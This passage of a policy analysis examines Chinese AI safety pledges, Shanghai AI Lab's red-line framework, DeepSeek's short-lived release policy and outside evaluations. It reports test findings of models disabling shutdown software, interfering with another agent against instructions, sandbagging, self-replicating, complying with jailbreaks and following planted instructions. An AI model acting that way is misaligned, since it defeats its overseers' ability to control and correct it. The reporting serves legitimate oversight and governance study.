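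Alternatively, the drafters may have thought the dangers were too remote to need red lines. CAICT's later work suggests this. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a 58-page report that CAICT published in November 2025, which ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT put loss of human control over AI at "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots, because it judged the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAICT also observed that Chinese safety tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators the following summer were likewise concerned mainly with information security and politically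 sensitive content, and less with catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

The two explanations are compatible but lead to different expectations. If the government mainly fears slowing the industry down, red lines will stay out of company pledges as long as growth is its priority. If it mainly doubts that the dangers are near, red lines could appear fairly quickly once the dangers look real. There are signs of growing concern. Yu warned in July 2025 that people could misuse advanced AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a September 2026 headline that the country's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks.

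### The version of July 2025

The alliance's pledge gained a second sponsor in 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Eight institutions launched it in February, during the Paris summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
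- the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and a second government-affiliated think tank, the China Center for Information Industry Development

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, unlike the British institute, which is part of the government. Its Chinese name translates as "network". *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that it had no dedicated staff or budget. An official from China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government supports it. So far it has mainly represented China in discussions abroad. It isn't set up to test models itself, but members such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab do test them.

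On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CnAISDA's members issued the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, a revised version of the alliance's pledge. CAICT led the work. Despite its name, the document is a list of promises for many companies, not the kind of frontier safety framework that a single developer publishes. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the first five commitments did not change, the sixth added a promise to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios, and a new seventh commits signatories to international exchanges on AI safety and to teaching the public about AI.

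The revision also dropped the sixth commitment's promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the closest the 2024 version came to addressing the danger that a system might escape human control. The revision therefore focuses more on people misusing AI and less on AI misbehaving.

The pledge still contains no thresholds, which is a little surprising because CAICT, which led the drafting, had helped found CnAISDA five months earlier, in February. According to Elmgren and colleagues, CnAISDA's founding document advocated "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. This favours Singer's explanation over the view that officials hadn't thought the dangers serious enough, since thresholds were apparently acceptable as a global proposal but not as an obligation on Chinese companies.

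The translation also suggests a foreign audience. The Chinese preamble describes voluntary commitments as the key to winning "the trust of society", while the official English version describes them as a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community".

### Did DeepSeek drop out?

Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If DeepSeek signed in December but refused in July, that would be a notable retreat by the best-known Chinese developer. The objection is that there was no second round. On this view, the July text was a plan for the alliance's future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first pledge.

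The July text consists of seven promises that its preamble presents as a code of conduct, so "work plan" describes it poorly. But the objection is probably right about the signatures. The text was launched by the members of CnAISDA, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks, and CAICT's announcement does not list DeepSeek or any other company as a signatory.

The list of companies appeared on a new website that CAICT and the alliance set up. Concordia AI found 22 signatories there, the original 17 plus five more: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models. The site also described how companies were implementing six commitments, not seven, which suggests that the signatures still applied to the December text. Because DeepSeek was one of the original 17,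 its supposed absence is weak evidence that it withdrew.

### What CAICT has collected and tested

The results of CAICT's request for information also appeared on the website, as brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI judged them relatively generic, with no detailed insight into what individual companies do. DeepSeek and the other signatories may well have sent CAICT useful material, but if so, the public can't see it or attribute it to anyone. For any of the signatories, the summaries don't count as publishing a framework, the second step of adoption.

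CAICT also promised in July 2025 to follow up on the pledge through "test verification" (测试验证). If it does this thoroughly, the Chinese pledge would have an outside body that checks whether companies keep their promises, which the Seoul commitments lack.

The closest thing to such a check came that November, when CAICT published its tests of 15 open-source coding models from three signatories, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. When the testers used more advanced methods to bypass safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

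Concordia AI doesn't describe these tests as a check on the pledge, and they didn't show that anyone had broken it. The signatories had promised to red-team their models before release, but a company can do that, find serious weaknesses and release the model anyway. The pledge doesn't require models to reach any particular score, and none of its six commitments requires a company to act on a high-risk rating from CAICT, which runs the pledge.

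No 2026 revision of the commitments has come to light. In January 2026, CAICT opened its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by saying that industry urgently needed a comprehensive and systematic framework for action, so it evidently didn't think the existing pledge was enough. The World AI Conference in July 2026, a year after the last update, would have been a natural occasion for another. Concordia AI's headlines from May to October 2026 cover a new edition of a safety framework from a national standards committee, experts' drafts of an AI law and talks with the United States, but no new version of the companies' pledge. A revision that added thresholds or a duty to halt would probably have appeared in those headlines, though a smaller change might not have.

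## Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework, which does set thresholds

The alliance's revised pledge of July 2025 had no thresholds, but another Chinese document released to coincide with the same Shanghai conference did. This was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. It has red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning. The lab also tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against the lines. Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026. (China's national governance framework for AI safety is a separate document.)

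The framework offers guidance to AI developers in general, so it is not any one developer's frontier safety framework. No company is known to have adopted it as its own policy, but in November 2026 Zhipu co-wrote a companion to it for open-weight models.

### From threat to decision

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the companion that Zhipu co-wrote, describes six stages that mirror version 2.0. A developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, tests the model, judges how serious the remaining risk is, reduces it, and assigns responsibility for the whole process.

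The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four kinds of risk, each with its own source:

- misuse, by outsiders who intend harm
- loss of control, from a model's tendency to undermine human control
- accidents, from human error or a model's misjudgement
- systemic risks, from a mismatch between the technology and society's institutions

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses E-T-C analysis to turn general risks into thresholds. The analysis covers the deployment environment (where people use the model, and under what oversight), the threat source (who or what could cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen). It identifies unacceptable outcomes, which become red lines, and concrete scenarios that could contribute to them, which become yellow lines.

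Suppose again that a developer's model might help someone make a biological weapon. The steps would go roughly like this:

1. The developer describes the threat. The source is a malicious outsider, and the environment is a public release with little oversight of users.
2. It works out which capability matters most. If dangerous recipes are fairly easy to find, the real obstacle may be that a novice can't tell why an experiment failed.
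3. It draws the lines. The red line would be an outcome such as a biological attack that the model made possible. The yellow line would be a realistic scenario on the way there, such as a model coaching a novice through the laboratory work.
4. It tests the model. The lab's tests check whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, how much it knows about hazardous biology and whether it refuses improper requests.
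5. It places the model in a zone. A green model can go into routine use with continuous monitoring. A yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If the model is red, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

For yellow models, Tse and colleagues write, version 2.0 relies mainly on checking users' identities, restricting the models' inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how customers deploy them.

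Under the AIIA commitments, the developer in this example could release the model with a warning. The Shanghai framework, like the Seoul commitments, specifies when to stop. Its red lines differ slightly from the capability thresholds in most Western frameworks because they describe harm in the world, and a model's test scores are only indirect evidence of how close that harm is. Two experts could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about which zone the model is in.

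### What the 2025 tests found

The lab tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025, and none crossed a red line. Eight were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. The other ten came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI.

| Risk | What the lab tested | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking exercises and unaided attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
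| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Whether a model can copy itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
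| Persuasion and manipulation | Whether a model can change the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusals and laboratory troubleshooting | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion | Whether groups of AI agents cooperate to commit fraud | No zone |

The lab gave no zone for collusion because that risk depends on more than a single model's capabilities.

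The results don't give a numerical distance to any red line. The lab's summary table rates the tests out of six dots, giving cyber offence two and persuasion three, but this is a ranking and doesn't show how many months of progress remain before a red line is reached. The trend is more informative, as newer models had gradually worse safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

The biology result shows how little the zones constrained developers. Shanghai AI Lab said it would need detailed threat modelling before making stronger claims. A cautious developer that could not rule out the yellow zone would presumably treat its model as yellow and control who could use it. But 13 of the 18 models were open-weight and already released, so their developers could no longer do this. The same applies to persuasion, where the lab did place most models in the yellow zone. No developer is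 known to have changed a release because of either result.

### The 2026 update

Seven months later the lab published version 1.5 of its test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It tested 13 models and covered far more of Chinese industry. Eight came from six Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. DeepSeek was missing this time. The foreign models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

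The update covers five of the seven original risks. It leaves out collusion and the biology and chemistry category, which the lab said in 2025 needed a more thorough assessment.

In cyber offence, the researchers distinguished between a model helping a human attacker with individual tasks and a model carrying out a whole attack by itself. To test for the first, they gave models hacking exercises in a sealed-off computer environment. The models quickly solved easy and medium exercises but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. They typically succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they couldn't find and correct their own mistakes. To test for the second, the lab expanded its own test, PACEbench, to 32 simulated environments.

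Other results were less reassuring. Reasoning models were much more persuasive than the previous generation. Models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of their fine-tuning data was contaminated. AI agents that built up their own memory and tools picked up unsafe shortcuts, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection. The lab also tested remedies, one of which reduced the effect of persuasion on a model's opinions by up to 62%.

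It is harder to tell whether models had come closer to the red lines. The 2025 report's summary table has a column for zones, but the 2026 report's table does not, and neither the abstract nor the introduction places any model in a zone. This makes the 2026 report less useful than the 2025 one for deciding whether to release a model.

Concordia AI fills part of the gap with a monitoring platform that tracks risks from leading developers' models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes record highs over a year in all four areas it covers, with the highest risk index rising 38% in biology and 50% in loss of control. The GPT and Claude families stayed at a low level of risk, while the cyber offence risk of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined. In an August 2026 headline, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had since risen "severalfold"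 and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The headline doesn't link this threshold to the framework's red or yellow lines, so it isn't evidence of a first red-line crossing.

### What the researchers borrowed

The evidence of foreign influence is much stronger here than for the AIIA commitments, because the researchers acknowledge it. In 2025 the lab cited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when it introduced the idea of frontier risks. One of its two main testing tools was Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute that runs models through complex tasks and records what they do. In 2026 Liu and colleagues followed Google in dividing cyber risk into help for human attackers and autonomous attacks. They justified the update partly by citing METR's finding that the length of task an AI agent can complete had been doubling about every seven months. Elmgren and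 colleagues described the lab's evaluations as building on global best practices.

Some of the resemblances are weaker evidence of adoption. Five months before the Shanghai framework came out, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposed four components: risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. The Shanghai framework's six stages cover much the same ground, and its title is almost the same. But the earlier framework drew on established practice in other industries, and the Shanghai developers could have done so independently. Tse and colleagues cite the international standard on risk assessment directly.

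In July 2024 Concordia AI also brought together Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a forum it hosted in Shanghai. A Concordia AI employee later helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the organisation contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) with researchers from Oxford and MIT. Both came out after the lab's first framework, so they can't have been its sources, but they show that Concordia AI belongs to the same professional circle as many of the people who study Western frameworks. The norm therefore reached the lab mainly through researchers, whereas it reached Zhipu through governments in 2024.

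The Chinese researchers also added tests for persuasion and collusion, neither of which is among the three kinds of ability that OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks. More importantly, the lab applied one set of thresholds to many companies' models, whereas a Western developer usually applies its own thresholds to its own models. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or to verify whether a model has crossed one. They warn of a race to the bottom if there are no common minimum thresholds. Shared thresholds applied by an outside tester would help, provided that companies accepted the results.

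### Has any company adopted it?

For more than a year, Chinese AI companies seem not to have adopted the lab's framework. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) listed frameworks for five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. A publication list at Tsinghua University includes the test report, Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), with a note claiming that "international AI safety institutions" had adopted the work. The note doesn't name the institutions or mention companies.

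The November 2026 companion complicates this. Five of its contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Zhipu. It adopts the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 and adapts them to open-weight models, for which the usual yellow-zone tools don't work. In the yellow zone, it now calls for a staged or restricted release. For instance, the developer could give access only to vetted researchers or only through its own servers while it decides whether to publish the parameters. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release.

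The companion also tells developers to set lower risk thresholds for open-weight models. They should judge a model by the worst that a well-resourced attacker could make it do with further training, and simulate such tampering before release. Zhipu claimed in the 2025 survey to have run such tests. Tse and colleagues add a fourth consideration to E-T-C, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The same model could then be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but not in one that doesn't. This makes sense, but it is hard to apply to a model that people can download anywhere.

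On a strict reading, the companion doesn't fulfil Zhipu's Seoul promise. Zhipu employees helped write its recommendations for developers, but it doesn't say that Zhipu will follow them. It also doesn't name anyone at the company who would decide to stop a release, or report which zone any GLM model belongs to. It cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example of good practice, but doesn't say whether Zhipu used the framework's lines to decide on it. The companion recommends setting thresholds by "holistic judgment" of all four considerations together, so an outsider would find it hard to show that a model had crossed a threshold.

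Still, a short statement from Zhipu that it applies these rules to its own models would be enough to bring the companion close to the framework Zhipu promised. On the five-step scale, Zhipu has moved from signing to the boundary between the second and third steps.

The companion proposes that the amount of checking depend on how a model compares with the best closed models, which bears directly on whether restraint by US labs is pointless. A release that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards, while one well below them would need only light measures. The companion also considers the added risk minimal if a model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

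This gives an excuse to developers that trail the frontier, as Chinese ones generally do by Amodei's account. But it also means that American decisions affect what counts as safe in China. A Chinese lab that follows the companion must be more cautious about releasing a dangerous ability if US labs restrict it than if they sell it to everyone, because the release then adds more risk. The "someone else" argument assumes that lab B behaves the same way whatever lab A does, which would be false of a developer that took the companion seriously.

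### Early diffusion, or experts talking to each other?

On an optimistic reading, the norm is spreading in China as it did in the West. Concordia AI and the Shanghai lab may be doing for Chinese companies what METR did for Anthropic, with Zhipu as the first to take an interest. The companion came sixteen months after the first framework, which isn't long for an industry first asked to sign such a pledge in 2024. Expertise is also spreading among researchers. In February 2026, another group, with members at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published its own system for evaluating frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

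A sceptic would say that these safety researchers would have held such views anyway, and that companies can ignore them. The lab has state backing but no known power to make Alibaba or DeepSeek withdraw a model. Concordia AI says its mission is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so its co-authorship is weak evidence of what Chinese industry wants. METR's idea became binding on Anthropic, to the extent it ever was, only when Anthropic published its own policy. No Chinese company has published an equivalent policy based on the Shanghai framework.

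The evidence favours the sceptics for 2025 and most of 2026, when the framework's only visible users were its authors. The companion is evidence for the optimists, but it comes from a single company, the one already most willing to sign international pledges and answer surveys. It would be more surprising, and stronger evidence about the industry, if Alibaba or DeepSeek reported which zone their next model fell into.

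## DeepSeek: tests reported but not published

Until December 2026, no Chinese company was known to have published its own policy based on the Shanghai framework. DeepSeek, the developer Americans most often name as the rival, published one on the evening of 3 December. By the next day, the document was no longer on its website.

DeepSeek had previously told outsiders little about severe risks. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek and gave the company an F overall.

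| Step | DeepSeek's position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sign a pledge | Signed the AIIA commitments only |
| Publish a framework | Posted one on 3 December, gone from its site a day later |
| Set capability thresholds | Three tiers, defined by comparison with other companies' models |
| Publish test results | Its own tests for harmful answers, and an outside risk assessment that it commissioned |
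| Hold back a model | No known case |

### The internal tests of 2025

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks, the severe dangers the most capable models might pose. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, the story relied on unnamed sources, the scope and timing of the tests were unknown, and attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed.

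This anonymous account is reasonable evidence that some testing took place. An established newspaper presumably checked that its sources were in a position to know. The claim is also unsurprising, since DeepSeek had promised in the AIIA commitments to red-team its models. But the claim makes the company look good, so an insider might have had a motive to pass it on.

The account doesn't show how thorough the testing was. A "frontier risk evaluation" could be months of work by biologists and professional hackers, or an afternoon with a public set of exam questions. Outsiders don't know which models DeepSeek tested, what result it would have considered a failure, or whether anyone could have stopped a release over a failed test. We can infer little from its silence, because DeepSeek often doesn't answer outsiders' questions.

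### What DeepSeek has published itself

DeepSeek released safety results in 2025 with its *Nature* paper on the reasoning model R1. Parameter's *DeepSeek Flags Safety Bypass Risks in Open AI Models* reports that R1 and an earlier model, V3, scored slightly above average in a comparison that included models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek rated R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls. Every model gave more harmful answers in response to jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules, and open-source models were the most vulnerable.

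These tests for ordinary harmful output measure how often a model answers requests it should refuse, not how useful the answers are. A model that gave wrong answers to every question about nerve agents would score badly on these tests but appear safe on a dangerous-capability test. Dangerous-capability tests matter more for open-weight models because users can retrain those models to stop refusing.

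General secrecy doesn't explain why the results stop there, because DeepSeek disclosed other information that was awkward for a competitor of OpenAI. It wrote in the paper's supplement, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, that some of the web pages it used to train V3's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's general public statement on safety is less informative. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, the company says that it has internal systems for managing risk, assesses its models' safety and red-teams them, but it gives no results. The risks it lists are all ordinary harms, involving false answers, privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. DeepSeek has also issued guidance on AI agents, which, according to Mint's summary, recommends restricting their permissions, isolating complex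 tasks and requiring a person to approve significant operations. This comes closer to addressing the danger of losing control of a system, but it is advice to users, not a report of DeepSeek's own test results.

The model card that DeepSeek (2026) published for V4 in April includes no safety tests of either kind. It describes the models' architecture, licence, intended uses and training data. Anyone may download the larger model, V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The card's headings closely follow the documentation form in the European Union's code of practice, down to an entry for "technical means for model integration", so DeepSeek probably wrote it with European regulators in mind.

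Later that year DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework, to assess the systemic risks of an updated model called V4-Pro-0813, according to Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Concordia AI published the assessment on 25 November. This is the closest DeepSeek has come to publishing test results on severe risks. However, NVIDIA (2026) dates the public release of the model's parameters to 13 August, so the assessment was published almost fifteen weeks too late to affect the decision to release them.

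### The policy of December 2026

On 3 December, DeepSeek posted a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The European code lists almost the same four, which again suggests that European law influenced DeepSeek at least as much as any American lab did.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assesses downloadable models separately from those offered through its website or API. When it tests a model intended for open release, it leaves out the filters that protect its own service. It then assigns the model a tier in each of the four areas by comparing it with other companies' models.

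Suppose that DeepSeek's next model gives some help with making a biological weapon:

- **L1:** If the model is less capable in this area than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can release it after routine safety assessments.
- **L2:** If it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but trails the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must analyse how close it is to a red line, reduce the risk and get approval from an internal ethics committee. It should also consider a staged release, according to IT Home's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.
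- **L3:** If it matches or beats the leading closed models, DeepSeek may not publish the parameters unless the analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety below the red line, which the company records internally.

This goes well beyond the AIIA commitments and counts as the third step of adoption. But the ability level that triggers a consequence is relative to other models, which is a problem at L1. If a careless rival has already released an open-weight model that is very good at helping with biological weapons, DeepSeek can release a slightly weaker one without any red-line analysis. The rule therefore allows a version of the "someone else" argument, but only when someone else has already released such a model.

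The comparison can also favour restraint. If American labs offer less capable models in a dangerous area, the threshold for L3, the strictest tier, is lower, so DeepSeek's models reach it sooner. The framework that Zhipu co-wrote has a similar effect.

The red lines come from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek defines five red lines, using the same E-T-C analysis. Actualno (2026), a Bulgarian news site, quotes DeepSeek as basing them mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. They are not numerical limits that an outsider could check.

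The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu Xiaojie (2026) doubts that companies will follow rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. That doubt applies to American frameworks too, but with DeepSeek, outsiders also can't be sure that the rules are still in force.

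It is unclear why the document disappeared. Guancha noted that the document had quickly prompted speculation that DeepSeek might abandon open weights, although the company reaffirmed its commitment to them in it. DeepSeek may have wanted to avoid that speculation, or may have posted a draft by mistake. The policy could still be in force internally, and because readers saved copies, anyone can compare it with a later version. Even so, one day online is weak publication, and DeepSeek should get only partial credit for the second and third steps unless it puts the policy back online.

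### What outside testers found

Because DeepSeek publishes its parameters, outsiders can run their own tests. CAISI, the US testing centre at NIST, released the latest known government evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), on 1 May, a week after the model came out. CAISI ran the model itself on nine sets of problems, two of them not public, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the sets in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

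To combine the results, CAISI used a statistical method developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight and converted the abilities into scores on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task.

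| Model | Overall score | Hard hacking exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1260 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 999 | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 749 | 32% |

The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times V4 Pro's. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results had suggested a gap of about two months, which shows why a developer's choice of tests needs checking.

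These numbers measure general ability more than danger. Only the hacking exercises directly test one of DeepSeek's four risk areas, and CAISI did not test for biological misuse or loss of control. The hacking results suggest that V4 Pro would have been well short of L3 in cybersecurity under the later policy. If DeepSeek stays that far behind, the strictest tier will rarely apply to it.

NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, looked more closely at safeguards. It reported that R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The US government has an interest in such findings, and the commerce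 secretary declared in the announcement that "American AI dominates". But the jailbreak result is consistent with DeepSeek's own finding that open-source models were the most vulnerable.

Neither evaluation covers loss of control. The best recent evidence on that comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that ran 34 tests on V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026 without funding or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, when warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. In a separate task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, but the model often seemed to recognise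 that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Why a company might test and keep quiet

One explanation, from DIGITIMES, is that Chinese companies stay quiet because the authorities are alert to threats from AI and the companies don't want to damage confidence in the market. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore non-profit called the AI Governance Exchange, contrasted this with American companies, which publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money.

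DeepSeek may have other reasons for not publishing its tests. A detailed report of how a model can help attackers might guide them, and an open-weight developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A bad result would be embarrassing if the company released the model anyway. DeepSeek also faces American allegations that it supports China's military, so it may not want to advertise a model's skill at cyberattacks.

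Some of these are good reasons to leave out details, but they don't justify publishing nothing. A company can state which dangers it tested for, who ran the tests and whether the model passed, without publishing instructions that would help someone cause harm.

Private tests may still make the world safer, because finding and removing a dangerous ability before release helps even if nobody hears about it. But an American lab deciding whether to delay a model can't tell from DeepSeek's releases whether DeepSeek would be equally careful. DeepSeek would publish no dangerous-capability results whether it tested thoroughly in private or not at all, so the American lab will probably plan for the worse case. The Future of Life Institute admits to a similar difficulty in its grading, since it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice using public information.

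Outside tests only partly solve this. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, stressed the value of independent evaluation, and open weights give researchers more to examine than closed models. But researchers usually get the weights only after the model's release, when it is too late to stop it. Their tests also measure what a model does, not whether DeepSeek would have held it back.

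DeepSeek could reassure its rivals more easily than a closed developer could. If it published its test methods and scores with each model, anyone could download the parameters, repeat the tests and easily catch false claims. But rivals couldn't check the safety margin that its policy requires at L3, because that margin would exist only in the company's internal records.

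## What Chinese developers publish when they release a model

DeepSeek is fairly typical of large Chinese developers, which rarely publish safety results with a new model. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found safety results for 31 of them. Reuters reported the figures on 9 October, and China Economic Review summarised them in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

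The percentage is low partly because of how SemiAnalysis counted. But Chinese developers are also well behind the leading American labs in comparisons between flagship models.

### The count of 857 releases

The nine companies are Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu. According to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, SemiAnalysis recorded each model's release date and licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

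A result counted only if it was a figure or a substantive finding about a named model. A general claim that the developer had evaluated the model did not count. The Indian Express reports that results could concern harmful or toxic output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A statement that a named model refused 97% of harmful requests would therefore have counted, even if the developer had never checked whether the model could help with a biological weapon.

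Only nine of 835 releases, or 1.1%, had a result available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The developers of the other 13 presumably published something too vague to count or too hard to match to one model.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more informative than the percentage about the fourth step of adoption, which is publishing test results.

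### Why 3.6% is hard to interpret

SemiAnalysis counted minor releases alongside major ones and did not apply a flagship's results to its other sizes and versions. A developer that released a model in eight sizes, each in two versions, and published thorough tests of only one version of the largest would score one out of 16, or about 6%, while a developer that released only that one model with the same tests would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the nine companies by their shares, because they name and divide their models differently.

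If the 116 research models were left out of the 857, the share among the remaining 741 product models would be at most 4.2%. Leaving out small variants might change the share much more. If each company had released ten flagships, and all 31 results were for flagships, the share among flagships would be about a third.

The starting date is also a problem because no Western lab had a frontier safety framework until September 2023. A Chinese release from 2021 without safety results is therefore not evidence that its developer rejected the norm.

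SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but they also release small models and minor updates. Their share would be below 100% by the same method, and we don't know how far below.

This kind of study misses private tests, as happened with DeepSeek. A search of developers' own documents could also miss results that someone else publishes. For example, ChinAI reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July 2026, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results.

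These limits weaken the finding about frontier models much less. That finding covers only flagship models and what developers published about them, so small variants and private tests don't affect it. The closest case to an exception came after the study's cut-off, when Concordia AI published the risk assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned. The study also ended too early to cover GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released in November, according to the blogger Willison (2026).

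### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The AI Safety Index compares Chinese companies with Western ones, which SemiAnalysis does not do. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. It drew on public documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise.

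The experts graded against a fixed standard and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 (score) | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
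| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Zhipu | D | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba | D- | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

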